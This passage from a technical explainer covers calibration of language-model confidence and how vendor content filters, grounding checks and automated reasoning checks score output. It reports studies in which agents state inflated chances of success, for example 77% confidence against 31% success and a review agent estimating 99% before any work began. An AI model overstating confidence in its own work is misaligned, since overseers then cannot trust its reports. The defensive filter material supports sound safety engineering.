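Claude Opus 4.7 has a far lower calibration error than Nova Pro, but the upper limits on their average confidence are almost the same. Opus 4.7 may have written equally high percentages and been right more often. Higher accuracy could also explain part of the improvement since 2025, because a model that always writes 85% becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises toward 85%. The runner-up, by contrast, must have written lower percentages than a model that is nearly always sure, because its average confidence can't have exceeded about 67%.

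These errors are probably larger than a customer would see in everyday use. The organisers accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models got them wrong, so the test consists largely of questions that models of the time answered wrongly, often with confidence. The answer key also contains mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 641 of the 2,500 items as they stood, revised 1,170 and left 689 as uncertain. Seven models gained 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on the corrected version. A model that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong, but a gain of 7 to 10 points accounts for only part of a 40- or 50-point error.

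### Written percentages, token probabilities and repeated sampling

Overconfidence also shows up on easier questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* asked 110 people and ChatGPT, over 100 runs, to estimate their own scores before and after answering the questions. On average, people predicted 17.96 correct answers, got 15.45, and then lowered their estimate to 16.72. ChatGPT predicted 22.69, got 16.30, and then raised its estimate to 22.92.

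An assistant's written confidence is sometimes no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. The test may have been too small to detect a weak link, but a doctor would have learned little from the confidence ratings.

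The meaning of a confidence estimate also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a percentage that a reasoning model writes before it starts from one it writes after answering. The first estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, given only the question, while the second estimates the chance that a particular answer is correct, given the question, the reasoning and the answer itself. If a developer mixes the two in one log, the resulting calibration figure won't accurately describe either kind of estimate.

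Studies disagree on whether written percentages work better than token probabilities. Tian and colleagues (2023) found written confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) got better results from agreement among repeated answers than from written confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews this conflict and shows that the better signal can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. This is unsurprising because "token confidence" can mean a single token's probability, the product for a whole answer or an average, and these can differ widely for the same answer.

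*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites research on reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, in which the models' written percentages usually tracked whether answers were right less well than their token probabilities did. The paper's experiments use open models with up to 8 billion parameters, whose token probabilities anyone can read. Customers of commercial reasoning models mostly can't repeat the comparison, because the APIs withhold these probabilities (see "Can a user or developer read a model's confidence in its answer?").

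Developers can combine written confidence with agreement among repeated samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested both signals across several subject areas, including mathematics. Averaged across models, written confidence alone had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.79 at the smallest number of samples, while the two signals combined reached 0.82 to 0.94 at the largest. In three of the four averages, the combination at its smallest number of samples ranked answers better than either signal alone at its largest. Asking for a percentage with each sample is therefore useful even when a developer can take only a few, since it adds information that agreement misses. But AUROC measures only ranking, so a high score is compatible with percentages that are all 30 points too high.

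Training can reduce overconfidence in the percentages a model writes. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a method that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors once the model has finished reasoning. After this training, the model expressed uncertainty instead of confidence when it was wrong, and its accuracy did not fall. Its internal activations suggest that the pretrained model already contained the relevant signal and that training improved how the model converts it into a written number. A customer can't tell from the outside whether a vendor has trained for this.

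### Confidence over a multi-step task

For an agent, even the meaning of "right" needs a decision. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues against asking whether the current step is correct, because a long task usually has many valid routes. Its target is

*c*ₜ ≈ P(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the confidence at step *t*, *h*ₜ is everything that has happened so far, and *Y* is 1 if the agent eventually completes the task. An agent halfway through a refund would thus estimate whether the refund will succeed. The estimate doesn't cover whether the customer is entitled to it (see "Should permission to act depend on a confidence score?").

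Agents' estimates of this kind are badly inflated. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks reported an average confidence of 77.05% at the halfway point but succeeded in only 30.77% of cases, for an ECE of 0.46. By the end, their average confidence had dropped to 64.99% and the ECE to 0.34. At both points, the ECE almost exactly equals average confidence minus the success rate, so confidence must have been too high in practically every band, not just in a few wild estimates. The early estimates were also poor at predicting which tasks would fail, although a warning at that stage would save the most work.

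*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar gap in software engineering. One agent attempted each of 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, then a second agent with read-only access inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73% for a GPT model that succeeded on 35% of tasks, 77% for a Gemini model that succeeded on 22%, and 61% for a Claude model that succeeded on 27%. Before any work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with the difficulty of the task. Calibration was best when the reviewing agent was told to look for faults. Even so, the estimates for successes and failures overlapped almost completely, so they were of little use for ranking attempts by how likely they were to be correct.

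*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested three ways of obtaining an agent's confidence and found all three overconfident but useful for ranking. It attributes the overconfidence to the prompt, which asks the agent to assess an action it has already chosen and so tends to produce a justification. Whether an agent's confidence can rank its attempts seems to depend on the task and on when the developer asks for it.

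### Which numbers rank, and which are probabilities?

Agreement among repeated answers, preferably combined with the model's written confidence percentage, is the best-supported signal for ranking a reasoning model's answers by how likely they are to be right. A shop could use it to send the least certain tenth of replies to staff. Written confidence alone is weaker and, given the neurology results, needs testing on the shop's own questions. An agent's forecast of its own success is weaker still, especially early in a task.

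None of these measures can be read as a probability of being right without further work. Token probabilities from a pretrained model on fixed multiple-choice labels come closest, but commercial assistants have been through post-training, so this may not hold for them. The share of sampled replies that agree measures how often the model gives the same answer, not how likely that answer is to be true.

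If a signal tends to score right answers above wrong ones, a developer can often correct its values by recalibrating it. In the table of ten answers, this means replacing each score with the share of answers at that score that were right, so 0.95 becomes 0.75, 0.80 becomes 0.67 and 0.60 becomes 0.33. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.251 to 0.208, but the AUROC stays at 0.69 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. Recalibration can't fix a signal that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because it would replace every score with roughly the overall share of right answers.

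The developer needs hundreds of answers with known outcomes to correct the confidence scores, and should test the corrected scores on answers that weren't used to set them. The correction applies only to the model and the kind of question it was based on. If the vendor updates the model, or customers start asking about warranties instead of refunds, the developer has to redo the correction.

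## What do the vendors' content filters compute and return?

The vendors' content filters estimate how well text or an image fits a category of harm, such as hate or violence. Depending on the vendor, the developer gets back a score, a level such as "medium", or only an error code. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Microsoft Azure's content filters, Google Gemini's safety settings and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails are all hosted, meaning the vendor runs the classifier on its own servers. They differ in what they rate and in whether they block content by default.

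### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's filter rates content and leaves any blocking to the developer. The shop's software can send it text or images in a separate request, or add a `moderation` setting to a request for an answer and get ratings of both the input and the output. The main model writes its answer whatever the ratings are. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes the ratings as signals for the application's own policy, so the shop's software has to read them and decide whether to show the reply.

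The current classifier, `omni-moderation-latest`, covers 13 categories, including harassment, hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and "illicit" advice (a question about how to shoplift would fit). Some categories are narrower versions of others, such as threatening harassment. For each category the API returns a true-or-false flag in `categories` and a score between 0 and 1 in `category_scores`. The `flagged` field gives the overall result. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the violence category is flagged. The guide gives no cut-off for either category. A developer who wants a stricter or looser filter has to set a threshold on the scores.

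OpenAI calls each score the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. It used to warn developers not to read the scores as probabilities, in wording preserved in the forum thread *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. OpenAI has dropped the warning from its current guide but doesn't claim there that the scores are calibrated, so developers can't safely assume that 86 of every 100 images scoring 0.86 for violence are violent. The scores can also change over time, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier and tells developers that they may need to recalibrate their thresholds. A developer who needs stable scores may prefer the dated version listed in OpenAI's API reference, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`.

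A low score can also mean that no check took place. Seven of the 13 categories, including harassment and hate, work only on text. According to the guide, an image sent alone scores 0 in those categories, although the war film example shows tiny non-zero scores there. The field `category_applied_input_types` is a better indicator, since an empty list means that the score applies to neither the text nor the image. If the check fails, the `moderation` field can contain an error instead of scores, and software that treats unflagged text as safe would then let unchecked text through.

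The filter covers the arguments and results of tool calls, but not the tools' names or descriptions. If the assistant drafts a threatening email, the threat can therefore raise a score before the email is sent.

### Azure's content filters

Microsoft's filter blocks by default. It runs beside the models on Azure and checks both prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes classifiers that rate the severity of each category as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filter blocks medium and high and allows low. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* gives a stricter default for the image generator DALL-E, which also blocks low. Customers can change the settings for prompts and replies separately.

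Azure returns the severity label to the developer in annotations attached to the response. Harmless text is labeled "safe" and never filtered, according to Microsoft's *content filter*. When the filter blocks something, the caller gets a content filtering error. A developer who sees the label "medium" learns how severe the classifier judged the text to be, but not how confident the classifier was or whether the text was close to being labeled "low".

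Microsoft has a separate check, called Prompt Shields, for attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards. Its classifier returns a yes or no instead of a severity. Microsoft's default safety policies include protection against such attacks in users' prompts.

Azure uses the same harm classifiers to check an agent's tool calls and tool results, though Microsoft still labels these checks as previews. A newer control, Task Adherence, comes closer to an execution gate because it looks for tool calls that don't match what the user asked for. Microsoft's *content filter severity levels* lists it among the risk categories.

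### Gemini's safety settings

Whether Gemini blocks on likelihood or on severity depends on which Google product the developer uses.

The Gemini API's filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and block content based on that rating alone. Developers can adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the safety filters). Google's *Safety settings* compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first may get a higher probability of being unsafe, even though many people would call the second more severe. A filter set to block only high-probability content could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

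These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google still blocks some content, such as material that endangers children, and developers can't turn this off. When an adjustable filter blocks a prompt or a reply, the request fails with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. The error includes a code such as `safety` or `jailbreak` but omits the blocked text. Google's sample error has a general message about harmful content, without a category or score. Someone testing the same prompt in AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out models, can hover over the notice to see both the category and the probability.

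For each category, Google Cloud's filter computes the likelihood that the content is harmful and the severity of the harm, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows a sample reply blocked as dangerous content, with a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium). The response contains these ratings and a finish reason of `SAFETY`, and its text field is empty.

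Google Cloud's default blocking method, `SEVERITY`, uses both probability and severity, and blocks a reply when either reaches the threshold. With the threshold set to "high", it still blocks the sample reply because the probability is high, even though the severity is only medium. The alternative method, `PROBABILITY`, ignores severity, as does the Google Cloud console, the web page where developers can adjust the same filters by hand. A setting tested in the console may therefore behave differently in code.

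Another Google Cloud sample shows that the strictest threshold can block replies to fairly harmless prompts. The prompt asks the model to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. In the Python version, the filter blocks the reply as harassment with a probability score of 0.72. In the Go version, the reply to the same prompt scores 0.0003 and is allowed through. The model writes a new reply each time, so the two probably differed in tone, and a developer who tries a prompt once learns little about how often the filter will block the reply.

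Google Cloud also has two settings that stop the blocking. `OFF` returns no ratings, while `BLOCK_NONE` still returns scores for the developer's own rules. Google restricts access to `BLOCK_NONE`, so some customers can't see the scores without letting the filter block. The main text of Google's documentation page gives `OFF` as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a list further down gives "medium and above", so setting the threshold explicitly is safest.

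Google also sells Model Armor, a separate service that screens prompts and responses and can be used with other companies' models.

### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

On Bedrock, developers choose what goes into a guardrail. The content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct (such as crime and fraud) and prompt attacks. The classifier gives each category a confidence of none, low, medium or high. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, a high confidence for hate means the statement is very likely to be hateful, so the scale measures likelihood, as in the Gemini API.

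The developer sets a filter strength for each category, and a lower strength requires higher confidence before the filter blocks anything. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "low" strength blocks only high-confidence harm, "medium" blocks medium and high, and "high" blocks everything rated low or above. Someone used to Google's strictest setting, `block_low_and_above`, could pick "low" on Bedrock and get the loosest filter other than none. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, from the cloud-management software company Turbot, gives the default in Amazon's console as medium strength for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks.

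A developer can run a guardrail on any text by calling ApplyGuardrail. If the guardrail intervenes, the response includes an `action` of `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` and the message the developer wrote for such cases. AWS's *apply_guardrail* lists five fields for each content filter: the category, the confidence, the filter strength, the action, and whether the filter detected anything. A developer can therefore see, for example, that a message was blocked because it was rated an insult with medium confidence and the filter strength was also medium. The response also gives the number of characters checked and the total, so the developer can tell whether part of a long text went unchecked.

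AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes a detect-only option that returns the ratings without blocking the text. A shop could use it for a week to see which customer messages a filter would have stopped. With the `FULL` setting described in AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, the response also includes entries where the filter found nothing.

The "confidence" in these results concerns only the harm label, not whether an answer is correct. If the assistant tells a customer that the refund window is 30 days, the filter will probably return a confidence of `NONE` for hate. This means the filter detected no hate, but someone who sees it on a dashboard could think the system has no confidence in the answer. An accurate quotation of a racist speech could return `HIGH`, which could be misread as high confidence in the answer. The same response can also include scores from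 Bedrock's grounding and reasoning checks, which do concern the content of an answer (see "What do grounding and reasoning checks verify?").

Denied topics let a developer block a subject that isn't harmful in general. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss investment advice. The developer writes a name, a short definition and up to five sample phrases, and a guardrail can hold up to 30 topics. AWS advises against definitions with exceptions, such as "everything except medical information", and against using topics to catch particular names or words. The result contains the topic's name, the action and whether the guardrail detected the topic. It has no confidence field, so a developer can't tell a borderline match from an obvious one and can adjust the filter only by rewriting the definition or the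 samples.

### Likelihood is not severity

A likelihood scale rates a message that is almost certainly rude but barely harmful above one that is ambiguous but very serious if meant. A severity scale ranks them the other way around. "Medium" therefore means something different in each of these products, so a company that switches vendors can't reuse its thresholds.

| Filter | What the rating measures | Default | What the caller gets after a block |
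|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Confidence that content fits a category, 0 to 1 | Rates but doesn't block | Not applicable; the application decides |
| Azure content filters | Severity, four levels | Blocks medium and high | A content filtering error |
| Gemini API | Probability, four levels | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | An HTTP 400 error with a code |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Probability and severity, each with a level and a score | Off from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards | Empty text, a finish reason and the ratings |
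| Bedrock content filters | Confidence that content fits a category, four levels | Medium strength for harm categories, according to Turbot | The developer's message, with confidence and filter strength |
| Bedrock denied topics | Detected or not | Blocks | The developer's message, with the topic's name |

Much of this documentation is undated, but some of it is clearly recent. Google's Gemini API examples use Gemini 3.8 Flash. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists Gemini 4 Argon among the models that support the settings in *Understand and configure safety settings*. A Microsoft employee confirmed Azure's medium default in December 2025.

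The categories don't match either.

| Subject | OpenAI | Azure | Gemini API | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment or insults | Yes | No separate category | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violence | Yes | Yes | No separate category | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes, three categories | Yes | No separate category | No separate category |
| Crime or dangerous advice | Yes | No separate category | Yes | Yes |
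| Attacks on the safeguards | No | Separate yes-or-no check | Yes | Yes |

A filter may still cover a subject marked "No separate category" under another category. Microsoft, for instance, puts bullying and stalking under violence. But a question about shoplifting, which fits OpenAI's "illicit" category and Bedrock's "misconduct", has no obvious place among Azure's four categories. On Azure, any refusal would probably have to come from the model.

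### Two messages through the filters

Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* includes the question "What should I do if I cut myself?", which the model should answer normally with the default filter on. Someone asking this most likely had an accident with a kitchen knife, but a person who self-harms could use the same words.

OpenAI's endpoint might give the question a self-harm score of 0.15 and leave the flag at false (invented figures). Azure would label it "safe" or "low" for self-harm, and the message would pass in both cases. With Gemini's default setting, the developer would see no rating. Bedrock has no self-harm category, so its filters might detect nothing unless the developer had defined a denied topic covering self-harm.

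If a strict setting blocks the question instead, the result may list self-harm as the reason, which helps the developer find the setting responsible. The result can't show whether the person was in danger, and someone with a bleeding hand who receives only a notice that the question was blocked gets no first aid advice. If the question passes, the filter checks the model's answer for harmful content. An answer that recommends putting butter on the wound would probably pass, because none of the vendors' categories covers bad first aid.

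In the refund example, the shop has cut its refund window to 14 days, but the assistant writes, "You can return items within 30 days." OpenAI's scores would all be close to zero. Azure would return "safe" in all four categories, Google Cloud would return "negligible" if its filter was on, and Bedrock would return an action of `NONE`. These results would almost certainly be the same if the assistant had written 14 days. A harm filter can't catch the error, because the two sentences differ only in a number and neither is harmful in the sense the filter checks for.

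### What appears before a block

Many assistants stream their replies, showing the text in pieces while the model is still generating it. The filter must either hold text back until it has been checked or let the customer read it first.

By default, Bedrock collects and scans one or more pieces of text before sending them on, which delays the reply a little. In asynchronous mode it sends each piece at once and scans in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that inappropriate text may appear until the scan catches up, after which the guardrail blocks the remaining pieces. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information such as phone numbers.

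Azure offers the same choice. It buffers text by default, but customers can get faster responses by switching to an unbuffered mode, which Microsoft's *content streaming* calls the Asynchronous Filter. In the 2024 forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer whose replies kept stalling changed this setting and reported that the model started responding at "lightning speed".

OpenAI returns moderation scores only after the model has finished the whole output. An application that streams text to the customer will therefore have shown all of a harmful reply before it can act on the scores. It could then delete the text from the screen, but the customer may already have read it. The application could instead hold the reply until the scores arrive, but it would lose the benefit of streaming.

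These delays matter more when software acts on the text. A customer may ignore half an offensive sentence, but if the shop's software acts on a reply before the scores arrive, a later flag won't undo the action. OpenAI tells developers to check the moderation results before taking any such action.

### One harmful request in a thousand

When harmful requests are rare, the share of blocks that are correct depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. Suppose a filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, which may be higher than the actual rate for an online shop.

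| Out of 100,000 requests | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 blocks are correct, or about 9%. In general, the share of correct blocks, known as precision, is

precision = (*d* × *h*) / (*d* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *h* the share of requests that are harmful. Here this is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), which gives 0.087.

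A better detection rate would hardly change the result. If the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, 9.1% of blocks would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise the figure to about 49%. It would also be about 49% with the original filter if 1 request in 100 were harmful. The same filter can therefore seem more reliable on a forum full of abuse than in a shop, where harmful requests are rarer.

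The filter is still useful. It cuts the number of harmful requests that reach the model from 100 to 5, while blocking one harmless request in a hundred. But a block is weak evidence against the customer, and a shop that suspended every account after one blocked message would mostly suspend people who had done nothing wrong.

The chance of a false positive also grows over a conversation. If a customer and the assistant each send ten messages and the filter checks all 20 with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This assumes that the errors are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster, so a customer asking about kitchen knives may run into several while most other customers run into none.

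### How often do the filters err?

The vendors' published accuracy figures can't be put directly into that formula. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives results for an earlier version of its classifier. On hateful content, the average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose from 0.417 to 0.551 after OpenAI added 69,000 selected synthetic examples to the training data. AUPRC summarises a classifier's precision across all possible detection rates, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

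The improvement is large, but the shop can't work out from either number how many of its customers' messages the filter would wrongly block, because precision depends on the mix of messages in the test. The filter in the table blocks 95% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 99% on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, but it is 9% on the shop's traffic.

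Error rates are also hard to infer from claims about language support. OpenAI reports that its latest update improved accuracy across forty languages compared with the previous model, but a filter could improve in all forty and still miss far more threats in one language than in another.

Amazon gives more detail about which languages it covers. Bedrock offers content filters and denied topics in two tiers. The older Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better. Even within that tier, AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists Vietnamese as "optimized and supported" but Welsh only as "supported". The difference in wording suggests that the filter is weaker in Welsh, but doesn't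 show by how much.

Individual complaints show that wrong blocks can cause serious problems. In November 2025, a customer using Azure to transcribe psychiatric sessions in Switzerland wrote on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that the filter blocked material clinicians were obliged to document, and that a request for an exemption had produced no visible change. Psychiatric notes are hard to filter because they are full of descriptions of self-harm, violence and abuse, and a severe description may be what the doctor needs to record. One complaint doesn't establish how often this happens.

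The shop can measure its own rate of wrong blocks with a fairly small sample. If it runs 300 ordinary customer messages through a filter and none are blocked, the true false positive rate is probably below 1%, since a filter with a 1% rate would block none of the 300 only about 5% of the time. Missed harm is harder to measure on real traffic. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, staff would have to read about 100,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones, so the shop would need a separate collection of harmful examples in the languages its customers use.

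### Why the defaults differ

Google leaves Gemini's adjustable filters off because of what it calls the model's "inherent safety", and it considers the model's default behaviour sufficient for most uses. This avoids wrong blocks like the one in the stubbed toe example. But safety then depends mostly on the model's own training, and if the model fails to refuse, there may be nothing outside it to catch the reply. `OFF` also returns no ratings on Google Cloud, so the developer has no record of what a filter would have caught.

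Microsoft made the opposite choice, and presents its default policies as a way to give customers a responsible experience from the start. The defaults burden people who have legitimate reasons to discuss violence or self-harm. In December 2025, a Microsoft employee told a customer that the medium-severity defaults can block legitimate input, especially text with personal or sensitive-looking data, and recommended a custom filter. The explanation is a little odd, since none of the four harm categories is about personal data, but it suggests that customers can't always predict from the category names what the filter will block.

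Amazon kept Classic as the default for speed and continuity when it released the Standard tier in June 2025. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) described Classic as better suited to applications that need fast responses. Customers who had already tuned their guardrails also kept the behaviour they had tested. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* still suggests Classic for customers who need time to migrate, but recommends Standard for applications that handle several languages. A shop that accepted the 2025 default and later began selling in Germany would have had a filter that didn't officially support German.

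## What do grounding and reasoning checks verify?

Grounding checks verify whether an answer agrees with text that the developer supplies, and reasoning checks verify whether it follows from a set of formal rules. Neither verifies that the text or rules are accurate. Among vendor products, these checks still produce the scores closest to a published confidence score for an answer, because the scores depend on what the answer asserts.

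Developers need such checks because a model can misreport a document in its prompt. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, points out that models often add unsupported information or contradict the text even when the documents are relevant.

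### Bedrock's contextual grounding check

Amazon Bedrock's check takes a source text, the user's query and the model's answer, and returns two scores between 0 and 1. The grounding score is for whether the source supports the answer, and the relevance score is for whether the answer addresses the query. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* illustrates the difference with a source that names the capitals of the UK and Japan. If the user asks for Japan's capital, "London" gets a low grounding score. A reply that London is the capital of the UK gets a low relevance score, although it is true and the source supports it.

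The developer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score. AWS rejects a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. When a score falls below its threshold, the guardrail blocks the answer or only reports the result, depending on the developer's setting. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the result contains the type of check, the score, the threshold, the action and whether the check detected a problem. A developer can therefore see how close an answer came to being blocked, which the levels from Bedrock's harm filters don't show.

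AWS introduced its Classic and Standard tiers for other filters in 2025 and has since extended them to grounding. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. Standard accepts both and scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently, but it requires customers to let AWS process requests in other regions. Each tier covers the same languages as it does for the content filters. The same answer can score differently in the two tiers, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds before switching. It suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for conversational uses of Standard. If a developer updates a guardrail without specifying the tier, the guardrail reverts to Classic without warning.

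A long answer can pass the relevance check even if most of it is off topic. Bedrock splits the answer into chunks and counts the whole answer as relevant if one chunk is. For example, a reply that gives the refund rule and then spends three paragraphs on gift cards would pass.

Bedrock's other filters skip text that the developer has marked only as the source or the query, so a developer who wants them to check that text must also mark it for those filters.

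### A faithful answer from an outdated page

Suppose the developer gives the grounding check the shop's outdated refund page, which still lists 30 days instead of 14, and sets both thresholds at 0.7. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Grounding | Relevance | Result | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return items within 30 days." | 0.97 | 0.95 | Allowed | No |
| "You can return items within 14 days." | 0.04 | 0.95 | Blocked | Yes |

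The check worked as intended in both rows, since the first answer matches the page and the second contradicts it. The model might have found the correct figure in a newer notice that the developer never passed to the check. Only correcting the page would fix the problem. With a higher threshold, even 0.9, the guardrail would still allow the false answer and block the true one.

Missing sources cause a similar error. If the reply begins "I have cancelled order 123" and the developer supplies only the refund page, that sentence has no support in the source, even though the cancellation went through. The developer needs to include the result of the cancellation call there.

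### Azure's detector and Google's API

Microsoft and Google sell similar checks, but their results have different units.

| | Bedrock contextual grounding | Azure groundedness detection | Google check grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit checked | Whole answer | Answer, with unsupported passages marked | Each sentence |
| Result | Grounding and relevance scores, 0 to 1 | Grounded or ungrounded, plus the share of text that is ungrounded | Support score, 0 to 1, with citations; optional score per sentence |
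| Correction | No | Yes, in preview | No |
| Languages | English, French and Spanish in Classic; the Standard filter languages in Standard | English | No list given |
| Longest answer | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters | 4,096 words and full stops |
| Source limit | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters (2024 figure) | 200 texts of 10,000 characters each |
| Documentation date | November 2026 | May 2026, except the source limit | April 2026 |

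Azure's main result is a yes or no on whether the text contains anything unsupported. Its fast mode marks the unsupported text without explaining why. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* recommends the slower reasoning mode, which adds explanations, for development and debugging. That mode requires customers to connect their own GPT-4 Turbo model, in the November 2023 version. The service also reports what percentage of the text is unsupported. This can be misleading, because a long answer with one wrong number can have a low percentage even if the customer asked only about that number.

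Azure can also rewrite the answer. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) announced this option on Microsoft's blog, and Microsoft still labelled it a preview in May 2026. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user asks for the current interest rate and the assistant answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction drops the date, so the user can't tell that the figure may be old. At the shop, the same feature could change a correct "14 days" to "30 days". Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and current. At launch, it told the press that the tool improves reliability but doesn't guarantee perfect results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

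Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* says the API's support score "loosely approximates" the fraction of an answer's claims that the sources support. The API treats each sentence as one claim and requires the sources to support all of it. In Google's example, the sources state that James Cameron directed *Titanic* and that Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio starred in it. An answer that names Cameron in one sentence and "Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" in the next scores 0.54, because the second sentence gets no credit for Winslet. The score means about half the answer has support, not that the answer has a 54% chance of being right. The API also skips sentences that assert nothing, such as "Here is what I found."

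The developer can set how strong a match must be before the API cites a source, with a default of 0.6. The citations are worth checking separately. In another of Google's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites a passage that never mentions 1997, although the other passage supplied does. The wrong citation may be a slip in the documentation, but the score beside it is 0.99.

### Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks

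Amazon has a second product that replaces the comparison of texts with a logical proof. A developer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, such as a returns policy, and language models turn it into variables and formal rules. The shop's policy might become two rules, in a notation that puts the operator first:

`(=> (and (<= daysSinceDelivery 14) (not isPersonalised)) refundDue)`

`(=> (or (> daysSinceDelivery 14) isPersonalised) (not refundDue))`

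The first rule means "if at most 14 days have passed since delivery and the item isn't personalised, the customer is due a refund". The second rule excludes a refund in every other case. The developer can inspect and edit the rules before using them.

When the assistant answers a question, several language models each translate the exchange into premises and claims. For example, "My mug came 20 days ago. Can I return it?" gives the premise `daysSinceDelivery = 20`, and the answer "Yes" gives the claim `refundDue = true`. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, then tests the claim. The claim is proved if its opposite can't be true together with the rules and premises.

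AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven possible findings. The conditions in the table follow *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by the service's developers, An, Bayless and colleagues. *M* stands for the rules, *P* for the premises, *C* for the claim, ¬ for "not" and ⊨ for "proves".

| Finding | Condition | Example at the shop |
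|---|---|---|
| `VALID` | *M* and *P* ⊨ *C* | Plain mug, delivered 10 days ago; the assistant promises a refund |
| `INVALID` | *M* and *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | Mug delivered 20 days ago; the assistant promises a refund |
| `SATISFIABLE` | *M* and *P* prove neither *C* nor ¬*C* | Mug delivered 10 days ago, perhaps personalised; the assistant promises a refund |
| `IMPOSSIBLE` | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | The customer gives two different delivery dates |
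| `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS` | Too few translations agree | Mug delivered "a couple of weeks ago" |
| `NO_TRANSLATIONS` | Some or all of the text fits no variable | The customer asks whether the mug comes in blue |
| `TOO_COMPLEX` | The input exceeds the service's capacity | A very long reply with many conditions |

Contradictory premises need a separate finding because any conclusion follows logically from them. Without that finding, the solver could prove both that the customer is due a refund and that she isn't.

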